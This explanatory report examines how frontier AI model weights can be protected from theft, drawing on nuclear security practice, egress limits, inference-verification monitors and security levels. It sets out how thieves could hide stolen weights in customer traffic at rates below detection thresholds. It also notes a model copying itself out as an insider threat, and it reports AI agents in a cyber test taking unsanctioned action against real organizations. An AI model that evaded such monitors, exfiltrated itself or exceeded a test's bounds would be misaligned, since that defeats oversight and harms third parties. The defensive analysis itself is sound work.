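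Brown and colleagues tested a possible remedy, regularly rearranging the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied on different dates don't fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but reassembling a whole model seemed much harder. After an interrupted theft, the developer also needs to find out how the thief got in, and may need to treat the copied part as permanently lost.

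Developers can at least make a stolen copy easier to trace. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words). But repairing their compressed model took training on about a billion tokens, so the test doesn't show that the mark would survive the kind of theft they describe. They also didn't test the mark against deliberate removal. A mark that survived would help investigators and might deter some thieves, but it would not raise P_I.

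### Limiting what leaves the network

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. In the path model, it adds delay, like a thicker wall. It works because weights are much larger than the text a model sends its users. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) helped to popularize the idea.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them "preliminary". It hopes eventually to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. Anthropic also says the work forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which has helped it detect and respond to other problems. It may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

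The cap has to apply to all outgoing routes together. If each of 10,000 servers may send only 0.1 megabits per second, the total is still 1 gigabit per second, and a thief who controls them all needs 2.2 hours to copy out the weights. IAPS lists several routes a thief might use, including the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, and a limit on the main connection doesn't slow down a thief who uses another route.

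An insider authorized to change the limit could remove most of the delay. Raising the limit from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second would move the critical detection point from the ninth day to the 73rd minute. This has the same effect as unlocking a door in the pump example, so the analyst should check who can change the limit and who would notice a change.

A limit also can't be lower than the traffic customers need, and a thief may be able to hide data in that traffic. Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model this way. They assume the thief controls up to 200,000 user accounts and can hide stolen data in up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive, and that defenders have a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day. The table applies their formula to the 3.6-terabyte model, using the maximum values for accounts and hidden data.

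| What an average user receives | Time without compression | Thief's chance of success | Time with 32-fold compression | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

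A company that adds video to its service may therefore weaken the protection of its weights more than any compression method would. It could avoid much of this by producing the video on separate servers, as Brown and colleagues suggest, so that the computers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

The thief's chance of success depends heavily on the daily chance of discovery, which is a guess. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the thief's chance of stealing the compressed model through text alone would fall from 83% to 15%. The times are more useful than the success rates, because a developer can measure its own traffic but can't easily measure its chance of discovering a careful thief.

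### Checking the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a developer to make it harder to hide data in customers' traffic without interfering with that traffic. A language model generates its words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second computer should produce nearly the same answer. In the proposed design, a separate server reruns a random sample of past requests and flags answers that the model was unlikely to have given.

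The two answers don't always match, because small differences in how computers do arithmetic can occasionally change a word. A thief can hide data among these differences, so the check reduces the flow of stolen data without stopping it. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. If a data center sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

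The two lines of research have to be read together, because a thief who could compress the terabyte sixteenfold would cut the 200 days to about 12. The defenders would still have far more time than they had without the check, but no longer enough to make the theft pointless.

Delay can protect weights even if nobody detects the thief, which is not true of a wall around uranium. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model may have lost its value by the time a very slow theft ends. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* named Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. A thief who began a 200-day copy that month would have finished in about September, after Anthropic had introduced the more capable Mythos 5. Such a delay protects a company's commercial lead better than it protects the public, because a model that could help somebody make a weapon can still do so after a better one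 appears.

A check that runs constantly also has to avoid constant false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that used Rinberg and colleagues' categories and raised an alarm at the first highly suspicious word. On four models, the rule raised a false alarm on nearly every honest series of 250 answers. Guards at Y-12 learned to ignore alarms that were often false. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine warnings over time, so the result counts against this rule more than against their method.

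Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence from many answers. They set the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, provided that customers' requests and the company's equipment stay much as they were when the company set up the check. In their tests, the method raised no false alarms and caught every thief who didn't know the seeds, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

Thieves who knew the seeds were harder to catch. On one model, the method always caught a thief who hid an average of 0.026 bits per token. On another, whose honest answers varied more, 250 answers were never enough to catch a thief who hid 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, a terabyte would need about 260 trillion tokens, spread over many billions of answers, so the method might still detect the theft in time. It might also never detect it, if the thief's changes stay within the normal variation. The method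 therefore protects weights much better than small secrets such as a 256-bit password or encryption key, which would need only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages of text.

These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the terabyte-scale models that most need protection. The two studies are not fully independent, because Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both. Both methods also need a trustworthy server to check the outgoing traffic. If one intrusion gave a thief control of both the traffic and that server, the check would fail. The alarm server that several sensors shared had the same weakness.

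### Carrying a drive out

A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized storage drive. Copying it locally at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes, and the egress limit would have no effect because the data would never cross the network's boundary. The delay would then come from doors, searches and the distance to the exit. Nuclear analysts know this kind of physical path well, including the role of insiders.

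If a thief takes a company drive holding the weights, an inventory can reveal that it is missing, and encryption may make it useless without the key. If the thief instead copies the weights onto a personal drive, nothing is missing, so the company has to detect the drive's connection to its computers or find the drive at the exit.

If the site's weakest path is already a thief carrying a drive out, lowering the network egress limit won't improve the site's rating. Forcing thieves to come in person still has some value, because they risk arrest in a way that a hacker abroad may not.

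The research on copying times mostly leaves this route out. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief isn't a physical insider, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude both stolen devices and uploads from an employee's laptop. Laptops are a realistic concern because a limit at the data center doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, though she expected this to become less common.

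### Which thieves does Anthropic's standard cover?

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 security standard, which it activated with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly serves the purpose of a design basis threat. It requires the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, and Anthropic lists the attackers the standard is meant to protect against.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
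| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | Nation-state attackers and others with comparable skill and persistence |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| Basic insiders | Sophisticated insiders |
| Broad, untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups | |

Anthropic's February 2026 report defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access and has little to do with skill, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers many of the employees who would be best placed to steal the weights.

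Anthropic had expanded this exclusion just before the standard took effect. According to Anthropic's history of its policy (2026), the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a revision on 14 May 2025 excluded both sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. A US nuclear plant cannot exclude insiders in this way, because its design basis threat includes one.

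Excluded attackers still face security measures. Anyone at Anthropic who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This works much like a two-person rule. Egress limits may also slow any attacker who can't change them. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim these measures would be enough.

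The position was similar in August 2026. According to the commentary on that month's report, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet reliably stop the most capable state attackers. The report listed ten important protections, including egress limits, but the public version withheld caveats about six of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how low the limits are or how many exceptions they have, which an analyst would need to know to calculate the delay.

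IAPS consulted 21 security specialists and concluded that AI data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It found no security standard written specifically for these data centers and urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop one. In July 2026, NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps in protection and makes basic recommendations.

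## Which nuclear protection practices suit AI data centers?

Nuclear practices that control what staff are allowed to do suit an AI data center fairly well, while practices built around guarding one room suit it less. Nuclear material sits in one place, few people are allowed to touch it, and a thief has to go there to take it. The weights of a leading AI model, by contrast, may be in use in several buildings at once, serving customers day and night, and a thief abroad can copy them.

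### A threat set by the state

A design basis threat works at a nuclear site because the government writes it using intelligence that operators don't have, and a regulator makes operators plan for it. An AI company usually chooses for itself which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's standard, for example, leaves out many of the insiders with the best access.

In 2024, RAND gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of AI model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five tiers by skill, money, staff and existing access. They then described the security level (SL) needed to stop each tier.

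| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data center, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guards, no weights on staff computers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, searches for hidden devices | 2 |
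| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated storage network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The number of layers matters only if the layers are independent. If each layer independently has a 0.5 chance of stopping an attack, two layers let through 25% of attacks and eight let through 0.4%. But if one administrator's password opens all eight, a thief who has it can get through them all.

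RAND did not write the levels as a standard that companies must meet. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

Others have since tried to make Security Level 5 (SL5) possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, an industry group founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), describes an attacker as a design basis threat would. The attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, and may spend years and up to $1 billion on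 one operation. The task force cannot require companies to plan for that attacker.

### How quickly does a cyber threat go out of date?

Since 1979, the US government has published an outline of the threat that nuclear facilities must defend against. Much of the physical part still makes sense, but the cyber part of a threat description can go out of date within months.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) describes testing three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

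| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. In April 2026, the best model finished one of the institute's easier, weakly defended networks in only three of ten attempts.

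Several of the test's conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit how much the models help public users with hacking. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no passwords. The network had automatic defenses, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, and the institute considers the result a minimum estimate of what they can do.

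In path-model terms, the test measured delay with nobody available to respond. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Data center staff who needed an hour to cut off an intruder would have had time if they noticed the attack in the first four hours. The test did not measure whether they would have noticed.

The target also matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the "hard" set and none of the "elite" set. The evaluation did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

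The trend is a bigger problem for anyone writing a threat description than any single result. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a two-year review period, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second.

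Safeguards on the leading models may not slow this down for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute cautions that this finding doesn't show whether such models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability. If they do, small groups could gain abilities that RAND assigned to tiers of much richer attackers. RAND warned that its estimates described 2024 and might change substantially.

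*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, November 2026) reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws. An AI company can't count on this to last, because its model weights are worth more to a thief than most companies' files.

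A regulator could review the physical threat every few years and the cyber threat whenever a new model passes a test that earlier ones failed. Analysts can also rely less on the forecast by assuming that the hack succeeds. At the pump site from the earlier sections, P_I is 0.478 if the network has a 0.7 chance of keeping hackers out, and 0.208 if better hacking tools cut that chance to 0.2. But P_I after a successful hack is 0.10 in both cases, so a site designed to keep that figure high doesn't need to be redesigned each time the tools improve.

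### Vetting staff, suppliers and software

Vetting is easier when few people can reach the target. At the hypothetical reactor in Sandia's course, 17 people per shift could enter the plutonium vault without an escort. Some experts RAND consulted wanted to give a similar number of people, in the low tens, access to model weights, but others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's researchers think better software could ease the conflict by letting staff use a model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

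Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades for staff who still need direct access. People in the top grades would be interviewed, as would their references, and those in the highest grade would work under intensive monitoring. The researchers consider this the closest a private company can come to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. A company cannot check job applicants against a government's intelligence files.

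Suppliers are harder to vet than employees. An AI data center depends on specialized chips, network equipment and the software built into them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that few companies make this hardware, so buyers have little power to demand changes. RAND recommends that companies at SL3 secure the whole supply chain, including air conditioning equipment.

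Some insiders may also be AI models. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as an insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it. Background checks can't help against a model, but limits on what any single account may do would apply to it as well as to a person.

### Two people to open, one to close

Two-person control transfers better than vetting because it needs no government records. A computer can also enforce it more strictly than a vault door, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorized people to approve critical operations on the weights, and at least two to be present in any room with access to them.

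The weak point of the two-person rule is the second person's attention. At a nuclear site, the two people can watch each other do a physical task that both understand. An engineer who has to approve fifty requests a day to run unfamiliar code may stop reading them, much as guards at Y-12 stopped believing alarms. For the rule to work, a company therefore has to keep such requests rare.

The rule could also slow the defenders. NIST, whose general guidance the draft builds on, advises organizations to consider this risk where people must act immediately. In a data center, it makes sense to require two people for raising the limit on outgoing data but only one for cutting the connection.

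### Zones in a building full of fast connections

Nuclear operators can isolate an alarm computer because it does a limited job and needs almost no incoming data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which makes it much harder to divide them into zones or inspect the traffic between them.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train leading AI models. It concluded that the standards work well for the ordinary data centers they were written for, but leave six gaps at data centers that train leading models. The right-hand column below restates each gap in path analysis terms.

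| Gap in the standards | Effect on an adversary path |
|---|---|
| They focus on traffic entering and leaving, while most traffic is internal | Low P_D once an intruder is inside |
| They underrate the network that staff use to manage the machines | One compromise may disable many protections |
| They don't fully cover specialized chips and their suppliers | A path may begin before the equipment arrives |
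| They don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies saved during training | More targets, some of them easier to reach |
| Ordinary monitoring may be unable to keep up, and stopping the machines is expensive | Lower P_D and a slower response |
| They rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment | A path may bypass the network altogether |

The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing NIST standards instead of starting from scratch. Thiergart and colleagues took that approach a month later. Their design has no connection to outside networks and keeps the weights in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and approved code may run in the enclaves, while researchers may experiment more freely on the rest of the network.

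This design conflicts with how AI companies earn money, because customers need to reach the models over the internet. RAND therefore made an exception for weights in commercial use and called for new hardware to protect them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends hardware that would protect weights wherever they are used. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to stay encrypted except inside the chip that uses them, but report that current commercial chips don't fully meet their requirements. Chipmakers need years to add such features.

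A company could keep its strongest model isolated for its own research and sell access to a weaker one. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to become more attractive as models do more AI research, because less of a model's value would then come from customers. Isolation would still slow the research. A remote office would have to be a secure facility to connect to the network, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

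### Attack exercises with an AI attacker

A data center can test its defenses more often than a nuclear plant can. A plant would need more than 40 years of NRC exercises to record the 29 straight wins that would support a 90% success rate. Running 29 attacks on a copy of a company's network would cost about $4,900 in model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and the company could repeat them after every major change.

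Twenty-nine wins against one model would show only that the network resists that model when it works in that way. Another model or a human team might find a route that the first model always misses. RAND therefore recommends that companies at SL3 also hire an elite outside team, give it access to their designs and code, and test insider attacks. At SL4, companies would try to steal their own weights, both manually and automatically.

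AI attackers in an exercise can act against real targets outside it, a risk that guards with simulated weapons don't pose. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A company that tests its defenses this way needs to confine the attacker to the test copy.

Data centers still need physical exercises, because a simulated network cannot show whether a visitor can reach the server room or whether guards search bags at the exit. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with such exercises and could share some of it with data center operators.

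### Guards, robbers and drones

Armed guards at a nuclear plant can stop a theft because the thieves have to carry the material past them, but guards at a data center can't stop someone in another country from copying model weights. They would still be useful against an armed break-in, which RAND lists as one way to steal weights.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its response times for physical alarms from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Guards have five minutes if the material is in the open and 15 if staff have locked it in an approved container. A server that runs all night seems closer to the first case. Five minutes is fast enough only if robbers need longer than that to finish after the alarm. If they could remove the right drives and leave within three minutes of the alarm, a site with a five-minute response would comply, but P_I would be zero. Encrypting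 the drives might be a better investment than moving the guards closer.

Data centers also face sabotage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that drones hit the two Emirati sites directly and that one landed near the third. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes them as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, and says that they took two of the region's three groups of data centers offline. The strikes affected banking and payments, among other services, according to Kahn (2026).

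No fence or guard force would have stopped those drones. In nuclear planning, the government, not the operator, would be responsible for defending against an attack by another country's military. The operator can limit the damage by keeping spare computers and copies of its data elsewhere. But an AI company faces a conflict that a uranium store doesn't, because each extra copy of the weights protects against sabotage but also gives thieves another target.

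### Is the protection worth its cost?

The case for nuclear-style protection is that a theft could do great harm or save a rival state years of work, and nobody could reverse it.

There is little public evidence of how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counts one or possibly two leaks of models that were leading at the time, though these may not qualify as theft. This record is only mildly reassuring, because thieves can copy weights without removing the originals, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

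RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so an attacker willing to spend $1 billion could have trained several such models instead of stealing one. Theft makes more sense if the attacker lacks the chips or knowledge to train one, or if the model is worth far more than it cost to train. Thiergart and colleagues have the second case in mind, since they designed their standard mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research.

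That is a good reason to apply the strictest measures only to the most capable models, as nuclear rules are strictest for the most dangerous material. But a company can't wait until it has such a model to start preparing, because secure buildings and new chips take years. The task force's plan is to prepare those early, so that a company could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. This would postpone much of the loss in productivity, but not the construction costs.

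### What do governments require?

Companies run US nuclear power plants too, so private ownership doesn't rule out strict protection. A regulator can inspect the plants and withhold a license. In mid-2025, the think tank New America found that US policy mostly treated AI data centers like any other data center, with no separate cybersecurity requirements.

NIST has since been writing AI-specific additions to its security standards, but says organizations don't have to use them. In early 2026, it was still collecting comments on an outline for one of them. These additions and the task force's draft give companies more detailed advice than they had in 2024, but companies can still ignore it.

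*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual route to binding rules. Companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their weights, and the government would turn those protections into stricter requirements as models became more capable. At the highest levels, companies might need help from intelligence agencies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* recommends classifying leading AI developers as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack.

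Some commercial AI models already run at nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos uses OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS. CSIS warns that as these laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their less secure partners. Strict rules at a laboratory would do little to keep a model's weights secret if the developer stored the same weights on a less secure network.
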